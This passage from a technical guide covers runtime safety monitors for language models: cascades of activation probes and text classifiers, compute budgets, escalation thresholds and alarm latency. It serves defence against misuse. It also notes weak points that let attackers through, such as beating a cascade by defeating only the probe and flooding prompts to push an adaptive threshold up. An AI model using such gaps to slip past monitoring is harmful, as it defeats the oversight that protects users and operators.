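With 10% misses each and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 5.5%, not 1%. The same formula works for false alarms. If their correlation is also 0.5, the earlier figures change as follows:

| Correlation | Either: recall | Either: false alarms | Both: recall | Both: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 2.0% | 81% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% | 0.5% |
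| 1 | 90% | 1% | 90% | 1% |

"Either" still has higher recall than one monitor, and as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, correlation shrinks the gain from a second safeguard without removing it. Correlation hurts "both" more, because "both" now raises about fifty times as many false alarms as the independent calculation predicts. Correlation also makes adding scores less effective, lowering recall from 99.7% to 96.7% in the bell-curve example when the scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each group.

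Adding the scores also counts shared evidence twice. If two monitors both react to the word "sarin", two high scores are only slightly stronger evidence than one, but their sum looks much more suspicious. Using real harmless traffic to set the threshold on the combined score keeps this from raising the false-alarm rate, but it can't restore the lost recall.

Two language models reading the same text are especially likely to err together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two judges trained from the same Qwen model with only the random seed changed. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge to a panel raised the panel's effective size, roughly the number of independent judges it is equivalent to, by only 0.11. On one benchmark, the panel's majority was wrong in 319 cases, and removing a single cluster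 of judges with similar errors corrected 150 of them.

Buying the second model from another company may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one dataset, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even if they had different designs and came from different providers. Neither study tested runtime monitors, but both give a reason to choose a second monitor that works differently from the first.

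### Do probes and text classifiers make different mistakes?

Gao shows that an ideal text monitor could do anything a probe can if it sees the same text as the model, because the model computes its activations from that text. In practice, text classifiers are far from ideal, and they are often much smaller than the model they monitor. A probe can use the larger model's processing of the conversation, which a small classifier might not be able to reproduce.

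Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested this on their set of recorded attempts to extract information about weapons. They compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two text classifiers, one built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from a model about a third of its size. The Haiku classifier's scores had a lower rank correlation with the probe's scores than with the smaller classifier's, even though the probe was trained on labels from a different text classifier.

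Low correlation alone isn't enough, since a monitor that produced random numbers would also have it. Combining the monitors gives better evidence. With each system set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chat, averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku classifier let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. Averaging the logits of the two text classifiers helped only modestly, although that pair takes more compute to run.

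Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose each pair's weights by trying them on the test attacks, so the results look slightly better than they would on new attacks. This probably made little difference for the pair combining the probe and the Haiku classifier, because equal weights were close to the best.

The Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues shows where the two kinds of monitor differ. Their selected probe and a prompted language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the same sets of prompts about cyberattacks:

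| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary short coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The probe was much better on known jailbreaks and the language model on stories, which is what a developer would hope for when combining two monitors. But these results are averages for each kind of prompt, so they don't show how often both monitors missed the same prompt.

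Combining text monitors with probes doesn't always improve detection. Gao compared text monitors, probes and combinations of the two, with thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5%. On a set of high-stakes prompts, the combination had a recall of 64%, against 50% for the probe and 38% for the text monitor, which used only wording. Part of the text monitor's deficit came from a stricter threshold, since it flagged fewer harmless prompts than the combination did. When the task was to predict whether a model would refuse a request, the combination and the probe alone both reached 72%. On attacks against agents, the combination caught one of 38 cases, while each monitor alone caught two.

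One monitor may also be much stronger than the other. Alfano and colleagues note that probes used alone usually perform worse than language-model classifiers, so developers tend to pair the two. But their own probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in agent sessions, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text, caught 72.7%. The researchers had set both to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data. A developer with results like these should check that adding the text monitor improves detection before paying to run it.

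### Anthropic's production design

Adding scores normally requires running both monitors on every case, which takes a lot of compute when one is a language model. A cascade avoids most of that compute. In the simplest version, the first monitor passes suspicious cases to the second, whose output is final. This is the "both" rule applied in sequence, since an alarm still requires both monitors to fire.

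The first monitor can have a low threshold because a flag leads only to another check. Anthropic compares this to passing a request to a manager instead of refusing it. In the company's first cascade, a small text classifier screened all exchanges and sent about 10% of them to a larger classifier. The developers set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data.

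The production system replaces that first classifier with a probe and keeps the probe's score for the final decision. It was built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and works in this order:

1. The probe scores every exchange as the model generates its response.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. About 5.5% of traffic reaches this stage.
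3. The software combines the two logits and flags the exchange if the result passes a final threshold.

The combined score is

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

Suppose the final threshold is 0 and the probe's logit is 2. If the classifier's logit is −3, the combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25 and the response continues. If the classifier's logit is −2, the score is 0.20 and the software raises an alarm, even though the classifier alone would have passed the exchange.

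A simple cascade would waste evidence by discarding the probe's score once the classifier had processed the exchange. By the Neyman–Pearson argument, a probe logit of 8 is still stronger evidence than a logit of 2 after the classifier has run, and keeping the score takes only one line of arithmetic.

In the month-long trial, the system produced roughly 55,000 escalations and 500 alarms per million queries, so the combined score cleared about 99% of the queries the probe escalated. At that threshold, the probe would have been unusable as the only monitor. Testers found serious weaknesses in this system less often than in Anthropic's earlier ones.

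### The Gemini cascade's two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues' cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score. It passes prompts that score at or below the lower threshold and raises an alarm for those at or above the upper one. It sends only the prompts in between to the language model and uses the model's verdict for them.

A very high probe score therefore raises an alarm by itself, as under the "either" rule, while a score in the middle raises one only if the language model also flags the text, as under "both". This suits a language model that answers only yes or no, since it gives no score to add to the probe's. In Anthropic's design, a very high probe score can also outweigh the classifier's score in the sum, but the classifier still has to run.

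To choose the thresholds, the researchers start with a cascade that sends every validation prompt to the language model. They then hand prompts back to the probe from the two ends of the score range, each time choosing the end that adds less error per call saved. This sometimes reduces the error, because the probe correctly classifies some prompts that the language model gets wrong.

The cascade with the lowest error sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, though an appendix to the paper gives about 3% for the same setting. The researchers measured a weighted average of error rates, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. The probe alone scored 2.64% and Flash alone 2.04%. Sending a random 8% of prompts to Flash would give about 2.59%, but the cascade scored lower than Flash alone, so the middle band must have contained many of the probe's mistakes.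 Sending more prompts to Flash raised the error.

The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cascade may not be more accurate than Flash alone. Most of the uncertainty comes from training the probe. The researchers trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data, and another 100 might have produced a better or worse probe. They also drew the curve of cost against error by trying thresholds on the test data, which could make the cascade look slightly better than it is. The evidence is stronger that a cascade can roughly match a language model while calling it on less than a tenth of prompts.

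A more expensive language model didn't help. Cascades with Flash did better than those with Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost.

### An earlier cascade

Both designs followed a study of a related problem. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built monitors for conversations that could have serious consequences, such as those about medical treatment or investments. Many of these conversations are harmless, so the monitors detected importance more than misuse.

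Their probe read one layer of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers ranked all conversations by probe score, sent those closest to the median to a language model, and averaged its score with the probe's. The other conversations kept their probe scores. The researchers also tried sending the conversations with the highest or lowest scores, taking the larger of the two scores, and replacing the probe's score with the language model's. Sending conversations near the median and averaging the scores gave the most consistent results.

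For most of the language models tested, combining the probe with the text monitor worked better than using either alone, even with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model that was less accurate than the probe. The exception was the strongest text monitor, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B. Adding the probe didn't improve on its best result, but the cascade came close with a fraction of the compute.

The averaging carries over to misuse monitoring better than the selection rule does. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half the conversations were high-stakes, which puts the hardest cases near the median. If only one response in 10,000 is harmful, responses near the median are clearly harmless, and the language model would waste its time reviewing them. A misuse monitor should escalate the highest-scoring responses, as Anthropic's does, or those in a band the developer sets where the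 probe makes mistakes.

### What the first monitor lets through

The text classifier runs only on exchanges whose probe score reaches the escalation threshold, so the cascade's recall can't exceed the probe's recall at that threshold, however good the classifier is.

In the bell-curve example, a threshold that escalates 1% of harmless responses to the classifier would also escalate 90% of harmful ones. Escalating 5.5% of harmless responses would catch 97.8% of harmful ones at this stage, and escalating 10% would catch 99%. The remaining harmful responses would never reach the classifier, so it couldn't catch them.

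A cascade also loses some of the benefit of pairing different monitors. Suppose the classifier would easily recognise an attack written as a story, but the probe gives it a very low score. The classifier would catch the attack under the "either" rule, but in a cascade the probe's low score would keep the attack from reaching the classifier.

An attacker can get past a cascade by defeating only the probe, but if the system flags an exchange when either monitor does, the attacker has to defeat both with the same exchange. Defeating the probe is harder if it scores every token, because an exchange that looks harmless at first can still reach the classifier once the model starts to answer.

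Sending a random sample of the unescalated traffic to the classifier would uncover very few of the harmful responses that the probe misses. In the example, about two harmful responses per million fall below the threshold, so a 1% sample would include roughly one of them per 50 million responses. The developer will learn more by running both monitors on a large set of known attacks and examining those that only the classifier catches. If many of these share a feature, such as an unusual language, the software can send all exchanges with that feature straight to the classifier.

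### Choosing a rule

| Situation | Rule to start with |
|---|---|
| One monitor checks an exact rule and raises no false alarms | Either |
| A miss is very costly, and an alarm only delays the response | Either |
| An alarm has serious consequences, such as blocking an account | Both |
| Both monitors can read everything and give graded scores | Add the scores |
| The text monitor is too expensive to run on everything | Cascade, adding the scores of escalated cases |
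| The text monitor is also limited to yes or no | Cascade with two thresholds |

A system can use several of these rules. For example, an exact rule about file deletion can stop an agent immediately while a cascade monitors the agent's text. The operator can also require both monitors to fire before blocking an account.

The developer should test the combination as a whole, because results for its parts can be badly misleading. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated a seven-part system's false-refusal rate at 60% from tests of each part, but the assembled system's rate was 83%. The developer should also compare the combination with the better of its two monitors at the same false-alarm rate. If recall hardly improves, the second monitor adds overhead but little protection.

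## Keeping the computing cost within a budget

If the two monitors in a cascade cost *c*₁ and *c*₂ per exchange, and the escalation rate is *e*, the average cost is

*C* = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

In Anthropic's first cascade, a small text classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units for the cascade. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. The production system replaces the small classifier with a probe, which uses almost no compute, and escalates 5.5% of traffic. It therefore uses about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much as the first cascade.

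Designers can also use the formula to find where to save compute. Halving the escalation rate in the first cascade would have reduced its compute by only about 12%, because the small classifier ran on everything, whereas the same change halves the compute when a probe runs first.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report the compute used by four systems relative to the oldest. The last column roughly converts these figures into the percentage each system adds to serving compute, assuming that the oldest added 23.7%, as Sharma and colleagues' version did.

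| System | Relative cost | Approximate added compute |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 24% |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 150 | 36% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 6.6% |
| Cascade of a probe and a text classifier | 3.5 | 0.8% |

The conversion ignores differences between the guarded models, but the final figure is close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic reports for the production system.

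The first cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but only part of that reduction came from the cascade. The newer large classifier already used a third as much compute as the old one, partly because the software around it had become more efficient. A developer who adds a similar cascade and changes nothing else should expect to cut compute by a little over half, from 1 unit to 0.43.

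### What a probe costs per token

A linear probe performs one multiplication and one addition for each of its weights. If it reads *L* layers with *d* activations each, it needs 2*Ld* operations per token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate this for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google whose dimensions they give as 46 layers of 4,096 activations:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000.

A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many as the probe. Gemma 3 27B needs about 54 billion. The text classifier would add 15% to that, and the probe would add less than 0.001%. Even if the probe read twice as many activations, the text classifier would still need over 10,000 times as many operations.

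More elaborate probes also take little compute. According to the formulas in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), an attention probe needs about four times as many operations as a mean probe, which is still negligible compared with what a text classifier needs. A developer can therefore choose between the two probes based on accuracy.

These figures assume that the monitored model has already computed the activations. The same paper tested probes on conversations from smaller models by feeding the text through Qwen2.5-32B and reading that model's activations. This takes about 64 billion operations per token, eight times as many as the 4-billion-parameter classifier needs. A company that rents its model and runs a probe on a second, open model would also have to do the extra computation of running that second model.

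Operation counts also omit the work of moving activations. Alfano and colleagues' probe reduced Beam's output by 4.8% when it shared the model's GPUs, far more than expected from its operation count.

### Choosing an escalation rate

An operator with a fixed budget can solve the cost formula for the escalation rate:

*e* = (*C* − *c*₁) / *c*₂.

Suppose monitoring may add 1% to the compute used for serving, the probe uses almost no compute, and the text classifier uses 15% as much compute per token as the main model. The operator can then escalate 0.01/0.15 ≈ 6.7% of traffic to the classifier.

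To find the threshold, the developer can run the probe on recent traffic and count how many requests would go to the text classifier. This requires no labels. With a sample of 10,000 independent requests, a threshold that escalates about 625 of them, rather than the 667 that the budget would allow, gives 95% confidence that the true rate is within the budget.

This calculation treats all exchanges as equally long. If the suspicious ones tend to be long agent sessions, escalating 6.7% of exchanges could take much more computing than planned, so the developer should count tokens as well as requests. In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues report that their cascade cost about a fiftieth as much as running Gemini 2.5 Flash on everything, but escalating 8% of prompts would normally cost about a twelfth as much. Both figures could be right if the escalated prompts were about a quarter of the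 average length. The 3% escalation rate in the paper's appendix would also narrow the gap.

*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds that keep the escalation rate within a budget with a stated probability. In 500 trials with a 30% budget and an allowed 10% chance of exceeding it, the cascades exceeded the budget in 3% to 4% of trials.

They also select cases differently. Usually a cascade escalates the cases where the probe is suspicious or unsure, but the text monitor may do no better on those. Pona and colleagues train another probe to predict how much the text monitor would help:

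*v* = *P*(correct label, text monitor) − *P*(correct label, probe),

where each *P* is the probability that the monitor assigns to the correct label. In one example, the safety probe correctly gave a routine note about a wrist scan only a 5% chance of being high-stakes, while the text monitor put it at nearly 100%. Escalating the note would have used extra compute to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

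With a 35% budget, this method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than McKenzie and colleagues' rule of escalating the conversations nearest the median. The advantage was 6.6 points with a text monitor that was usually worse than the probe. In that case, the cascade escalated only about 35% of conversations even when its budget allowed 80%. However, half the test conversations were high-stakes, so the gains may differ on traffic where harm is rare.

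For ordinary traffic, the amount of computing a cascade needs depends almost entirely on harmless requests. *StepShield* (2026) describes a cascade for agents in which simple pattern-matching rules settle about 74% of steps and escalate the rest to a language model. When the share of misbehaving agents rose from 1% to 20%, the escalation rate rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%.

A misuse cascade's escalation rate would be less stable during a large attack, because the cascade is meant to escalate nearly everything harmful. If it escalates 5.5% of harmless exchanges and 98% of harmful ones, it would escalate 6.4% of all exchanges when 1% are harmful and 24% when 20% are harmful.

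### Why random checks miss most harm

An operator could also save compute by running the text classifier on a random 10% of responses. But this would miss at least 90% of harmful responses on average, however accurate the classifier is, because it never reads them. In general, if the classifier reads a random share *s* of responses and catches a share *r* of the harmful ones it reads, expected recall is

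*s* × *r* ≤ *s*.

A cascade can also send 10% of traffic to the text classifier, but it uses a probe to select which responses to send. In the bell-curve example from the previous section, a probe that escalates 10% of harmless responses also escalates 99% of harmful ones. If the text classifier catches 95% of those, overall recall is about 94%, compared with 9.5% when the 10% is selected at random.

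Random checks are still useful for finding people who attack repeatedly. If each harmful response has a 9.5% chance of detection, someone who obtains 50 of them has a 99% chance of being caught at least once. By then, though, the attacker may already have what they wanted.

### Switching monitoring on and off

Ordinary programs can also produce too many events to check. *Software Monitoring with Controllable Overhead* (Huang, Seyster and colleagues, 2012) describes a feedback controller that keeps the extra running time close to a target set by the user. The controller measures how much time monitoring has taken and switches monitoring off while that figure is too high.

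The simpler version uses one controller for the whole program. The software keeps two copies of each function, one with monitoring code and one without. Whenever the program calls a function, the controller compares the share of time spent on monitoring so far with the target. If the share is above the target, the program runs the unmonitored copy.

This can miss rare events, because a burst of activity elsewhere may have used up the budget when they happen. Huang and colleagues therefore built another version that gives each source of events its own controller. Suppose the controller waits *τ* milliseconds for an event and the monitor takes *p* milliseconds to process it. To keep monitoring at a share *m* of the time, the controller then switches it off for

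*d* = *p*/*m* − (*τ* + *p*).

If the monitor waits 3 milliseconds and spends 1 millisecond processing, a 10% target share requires a 10-millisecond cycle, so monitoring stays off for the remaining 6 milliseconds. A source that produces few events never reaches its limit, so the monitor processes all of them. A central controller periodically gives the unused time to busier sources.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on a file-compression program and a text-search program, with a monitor that recorded the smallest and largest value of each variable. With the overhead target set to zero, the controller added 4% to the running time. A different monitor, which detected neglected areas of memory, had a base overhead of 1.1%. On the compression program, the simpler controller followed overhead targets from 10% to 140%. On the search program, which spent most of its time waiting for the disk,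 the monitor captured 99.7% of events at an overhead of 9%.

With a 10% target, the two designs had similar overall accuracy. The design with separate controllers was more accurate for rarely updated variables but less accurate for those updated more than a million times. The simpler design recorded almost nothing about three variables that the compression program updated between 10 and 100 times, because the updates came during busy periods.

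Skipping events worked here partly because neighbouring events were similar. If a program counts from 1 to 1,000,000, a monitor can miss most of the steps and still find nearly the right range. But a monitor can learn very little about the next response from one harmful response, so an operator shouldn't switch off the probe in the same way.

The controller could instead adjust the escalation threshold while the probe continues to read everything. If the text classifier has used more than its share of compute over the past minute, the controller raises the threshold slightly. It lowers the threshold again when usage falls.

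An attacker could send thousands of suspicious but harmless prompts to push the threshold up, then send a real attack. Separate budgets for each customer would limit the damage, much as separate controllers protect rare events. The operator should also set a maximum threshold, even if this means going over budget during an attack.

### Filling the gaps

If a monitor for an exact rule misses events, it may no longer be able to determine whether the program is complying. Suppose the monitor for the consent rule misses five events and then records the agent sending the customer's data. Whether this is a violation depends on whether the customer withdrew consent during the missed events.

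*Adaptive Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues, 2012) estimates the answer with a hidden Markov model. The model assumes that the program moves at random between a few unobserved states, each of which makes some events more likely than others. For example, a support conversation might move between "routine" and "dispute", with withdrawals much more common during disputes. Software can learn the probabilities from complete recordings.

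The monitor keeps a probability for every combination of program state and rule state. When it sees an event, it updates these probabilities using the model. When it reaches a gap, it averages over the events that could have happened and over the possible lengths of the gap. In the simplest case, with only one program state and a 2% chance that any event is a withdrawal, the chance of at least one withdrawal in five missing events is

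1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%.

There is about a 10% chance that the agent has just broken the rule, assuming that none of the missing events involved sending data and that a withdrawal wouldn't affect how often the agent sends data. Because this is an estimate, the monitor is no longer sound.

The estimation also takes compute, which can force the monitor to skip more events and make its estimates worse. Bartocci and colleagues therefore do most of the calculation in advance. They build a graph of the probability distributions the monitor might reach and merge those that are nearly the same, though each merger can add a small error. While the program runs, the monitor only has to follow one link in the graph per event. The graphs in their tests had about 12,000 to 33,000 nodes.

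This is practical for an agent with a small set of tool calls but much less useful for harmful prose, because nobody can tell from a model of past conversations what a particular unread response contained.

### Giving more attention to risky runs

Bartocci and colleagues also use the estimates to divide the monitoring budget among the objects being monitored. They calculate the expected number of steps before each object commits a violation, and give more of the budget to objects with fewer expected steps.

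The test used part of the Linux operating system and checked the rule that a program must hold a lock before it changes certain data. The monitor watched a random share of function calls. In two of the three arrangements, it also continuously watched one object per thread, chosen either at random or by risk. The table shows how often the monitor detected a deliberately inserted error.

| Function calls monitored | No object watched continuously | Random object | Riskiest object |
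|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.0% | 57.4% | 50.1% |
| 75% | 31.2% | 69.3% | 79.4% |
| 85% | 34.1% | 72.3% | 85.1% |

Choosing objects by risk worked better than choosing at random at the two higher levels but worse at 50%, perhaps because the monitor had missed too much to estimate risk well. Most threads had only two objects to choose from, so random choice was already fairly effective. Monitoring more calls didn't always help. In a version of the program without the error, false alarms rose from 17 at 75% to 5,449 at 85% when the monitor watched the riskiest object, and the researchers couldn't yet explain why.

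An agent operator can apply the same idea without estimating any probabilities. For the consent rule, the monitor only has to check for a withdrawal of consent until one occurs. If the ban is permanent, it then only has to check for data being sent, so it can run one labeller at a time and still catch every violation that running both would catch.

*Selective Monitoring* (Grigore and Kiefer, 2018) studies monitors that skip unnecessary observations. It shows that if each event reveals the program's exact state, an algorithm can efficiently find a monitor that makes the fewest observations on average. For systems with hidden states, it proves that the general problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve it in every case.

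### Probes that do more work on hard cases

A probe can also vary how much computation it does. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with a linear probe and add terms that combine several activations. A term that multiplies two activations, for example, lets the probe respond to a pattern that appears only when both are high. Further terms combine three, four or five.

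There are far too many possible combinations to give each its own weight, so the researchers use a compressed form:

*s* = *b* + *w* · *z* + Σₖ Σᵣ *λ*ₖᵣ (*u*ₖᵣ · *z*)ᵏ.

Here *z* is the average of the prompt's activations, and *b* + *w* · *z* is the linear probe. *k* runs from 2 to 5, and for each *k*, *r* runs over 64 learned lists of weights. The probe calculates the linear score first. If the resulting probability is close to 0 or 1, the probe stops. Otherwise, it adds the next term and checks again.

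Oldfield and colleagues train the linear probe first, fix its weights, then train each new term to improve on the terms before it. Ordinary training would adjust all the terms to work together, so evaluating only the first few could give poor results.

On one benchmark of harmful prompts, using all five levels raised the F1 score from 88.0% to 88.9% for Gemma 3 27B and from 86.7% to 88.1% for gpt-oss-20b. The score barely changed for Qwen3-30B. Stopping early often gave results close to those of the full version and took only slightly more computation than a linear probe. But additional terms didn't always improve accuracy, and the experiments mainly covered prompts.

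The saving is also tiny in absolute terms. With 5,000 activations, the full calculation takes about 2.6 million operations per prompt, while a 4-billion-parameter text classifier needs 8 billion for a single token. An operator could run all five levels on every prompt without noticing the extra compute. The method is therefore more useful for improving a probe's accuracy than for saving compute.

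Stopping early matters more when the later steps require a lot of computation. *D²-Monitor* (2026) applies the idea to diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly refining a whole passage. A linear probe scores every round of refinement, and a larger probe examines only the cases where those scores stay close to the decision boundary. With the more computationally demanding of the two larger probes tested, this took 3.5 to 7 times less computation than running that probe on every case.

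### When traffic peaks

The cost formula gives an average, but a service also needs enough capacity for its busiest hour. Suppose a service handles 1,000 exchanges a second and escalates 5.5% of them, so the text classifier receives 55 a second. If traffic triples, it receives 165. If the GPUs can handle only 100, the software has to delay or skip 65 checks every second.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares three ways of handling an overload. The researchers replayed security logs through a detector at increasing speeds. Once the wait passed 60 seconds, the system either kept every event in the queue, dropped new events, or dropped only a category that had not measurably helped detection. That category made up 14% of events. Delays in the table are 99th percentiles, so 1% of events waited longer.

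| Replay speed | Queue everything | Drop new events | Drop low-value events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000× | 70.0% recall, 10-second delay | 70.0% recall, 0.2% dropped | 70.0% recall, 18-second delay |
| 30,000× | 70.0% recall, 4.7-hour delay | 68.7% recall, 25% dropped | 69.0% recall, 3.8-hour delay |
| 100,000× | 70.0% recall, 85-hour delay | 42.9% recall, 72% dropped | 69.0% recall, 62-hour delay |

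Queuing every event preserved recall, but a verdict that arrives hours late can't stop a response. Dropping low-value events barely affected recall, but delays still grew once the remaining events exceeded the detector's capacity. The researchers recommend having enough capacity for peak load. If capacity still runs short, the system should drop low-value events first and include a notice in its alerts if it has to drop any others.

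A language model's operator can start by postponing work that doesn't affect live responses, such as random audits and detailed reports. *Decoupling Inference from State Updates in Low-Latency Feature Engines via Probabilistic Thinning* (2026) takes a similar approach to fraud detection, in which the system still checks every transaction, as it has to, but updates the stored history only some of the time.

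If this isn't enough, the software can raise the escalation threshold. In the bell-curve example, halving the share of harmless responses that the probe escalates, from 5.5% to 2.75%, reduces the share of harmful responses reaching the text classifier from 97.8% to about 95.4%. Dropping half the escalated responses at random would save about the same amount of computing but reduce that share to 48.9%.

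The probe and any exact rules about irreversible actions should keep running, since they use so little compute. The operator should also check what the monitoring software does when it falls behind. By default, *Undercurrent* lets a slow asynchronous probe lose data rather than delay the model, so some text may go unchecked during a peak.

When there isn't time to run the text classifier on a response, the software can use the probe's score alone, with a threshold strict enough to avoid many false alarms. If a miss could be very serious, the operator may prefer to hold these responses or accept fewer new requests. The operator can also save unchecked responses and run the text classifier on them overnight, when GPUs are idle. This is too late to stop a harmful response, but the operator can still identify the account responsible.

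## Shortening the delay between harmful text and the alarm

Intervention latency, the delay between the first harmful token and the moment the response stops, has four parts. The monitor needs some harmful text before it can recognise the harm. Averaging scores or waiting for a full batch may delay detection by more tokens. The monitor then takes time to compute its result, and the software takes time to stop the stream. The model keeps generating text during this delay unless the software holds the next token.

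Suppose the monitor needs *e* tokens of evidence and loses *w* to averaging or batching. If the verdict takes *v* seconds, stopping takes *s* seconds and the model writes *r* tokens per second, the latency in tokens is

*e* + *w* + *r*(*v* + *s*).

Dividing by *r* gives the latency in seconds. Here is an example for a model that writes 50 tokens per second and a text classifier that reads them in batches of 20:

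| Part of the delay | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text needed as evidence | 7 | 0.14 |
| Average wait for the batch to fill | 10 | 0.20 |
| Computing the verdict | 1 | 0.02 |
| Stopping the stream | 5 | 0.10 |
| Total | 23 | 0.46 |

Checking every token would shorten the delay by ten tokens, while halving the classifier's computing time would shorten it by only half a token. Checking text in larger chunks would make the delay much longer. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for language models, reports that NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails software checks streamed responses in chunks of 200 tokens by default. At that size, the average wait would be about 100 tokens, or two seconds.

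A faster model makes the last two parts of the delay more important. At 336 tokens per second, the model writes 40 tokens instead of 6 during the 0.12 seconds of computing and stopping. The total delay falls to 0.17 seconds, but the model writes 57 harmful tokens in that time instead of 23.

An inline monitor checks each token before it is released, so no text reaches the user while the monitor computes. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this by reading the activations of Qwen3-8B. It added 2.33 milliseconds per token, so every user waits about 12% longer for a full response of 1,024 tokens (21.7 seconds instead of 19.3).

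An asynchronous monitor doesn't slow the model, but it can fall behind. The text classifier in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) takes about 22 milliseconds per token, so it can read a response at about 45 tokens per second. If the model writes 53 per second, as Qwen3-8B did without its monitor, the classifier falls about eight tokens further behind every second unless it reads several tokens per step. The classifier can process 64 responses together in almost the same time as one, but this doesn't help it keep up with any single response.

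### The delay from averaging

The exponential moving average from the section on probes gives the latest score a weight of *α* and the previous average a weight of 1 − *α*. Suppose a probe's logit is −4 on harmless text and jumps to 4 when the harm begins, and the alarm threshold is 2. The average starts 8 below its new level, and each token closes a share *α* of the remaining gap. After *n* harmful tokens, the average is

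4 − 8(1 − *α*)ⁿ.

The monitor raises the alarm once the gap shrinks to 2. With a weight of 1/2, the gap goes from 8 to 4 to 2, so the alarm takes two tokens. With a weight of 1/16, it takes 22 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, those 22 tokens take 0.44 seconds, nearly as long as the whole delay in the earlier example.

The faster setting raises more false alarms. In the history essay that mentions sarin once, the probe's logit jumps from −4 to 8 for a single word. With a weight of 1/16, the average rises only to −3.25, but with a weight of 1/2 it reaches 2 and sets off the alarm.

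Smaller errors can also add up. Suppose the logit wrongly jumps to 4 on one harmless token in 100, independently each time. With a weight of 1/2, two such tokens in a row are enough to trigger an alarm, and this happens in about 5% of harmless 500-token responses. With a weight of 1/16, a false alarm would be extremely unlikely. But real errors cluster, so a harmless paragraph about sarin could still keep the average high long enough to trigger one.

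To compare the weights fairly, a developer has to give each one a threshold that produces the same false-alarm rate. Suppose the logits vary independently around −4 for harmless text and 4 for harmful text, with a standard deviation of 3. In the last column below, each threshold is above −4 by five standard deviations of the averaged score. If the scores follow a bell curve, harmless text would exceed the threshold at about one token in 3.5 million.

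| Weight of the latest score | Tokens to alarm, threshold of 2 | Tokens to alarm, equal false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 22 | 7 |
| 1/8 | 11 | 5 |
| 1/4 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 2 | Average never gets there |

The weight of 1/16 looked slow because the developer's threshold was far higher than necessary, given how much noise that weight removes. The weight of 1/2 removes too little noise, so its threshold has to be 4.7, which is higher than the typical score on harmful text.

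Switching from a plain average to a moving average after training, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues did, also changes the delay. With the threshold at 2, their plain 16-token average would take 12 tokens to raise the alarm. The moving average closest to it in both delay and noise has a weight of about 1/8. A developer who assumed that 16 tokens meant a weight of 1/16 would nearly double the delay.

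### Adding up the evidence

Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that studies how to detect a change soon after it happens without raising too many false alarms. It assumes that the scores follow one pattern up to some unknown moment and a different one afterwards. Xie recommends it for detecting changes in a model's behaviour across many conversations, but it also suits detecting when a single response turns harmful.

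The theory measures false alarms by the mean run length, the average number of harmless tokens that the monitor reads before it raises one. It measures speed by the expected detection delay, the average number of tokens between harm onset and the alarm. If *T* is the token at which the alarm comes and *θ* is the harm onset, these are

*γ* = E[*T*], when no harm ever begins, and

*d* = E[max(0, *T* − *θ*)], when harm begins at *θ*.

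The earlier target of interrupting one in 2,000 harmless responses corresponds to a mean run length of about a million tokens.

The CUSUM rule, short for "cumulative sum", goes back to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. The monitor keeps a running total of the evidence for harm. A score that is more common in harmful text raises the total, and one that is more common in harmless text lowers it. The total can't fall below zero, and the monitor raises the alarm when it reaches a threshold *h*. If *x*ₜ is the score at token *t*, the total is

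*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + log [*p*(*x*ₜ | harmful) / *p*(*x*ₜ | harmless)]).

Suppose a probe gives a high score to 50% of harmful tokens and 5% of harmless ones. A high score adds log(0.50/0.05) = 2.30 to the total, and a low score subtracts log(0.95/0.50) = 0.64. With a threshold of 4.6, six tokens might go like this:

| Score | Low | Low | High | Low | High | High |
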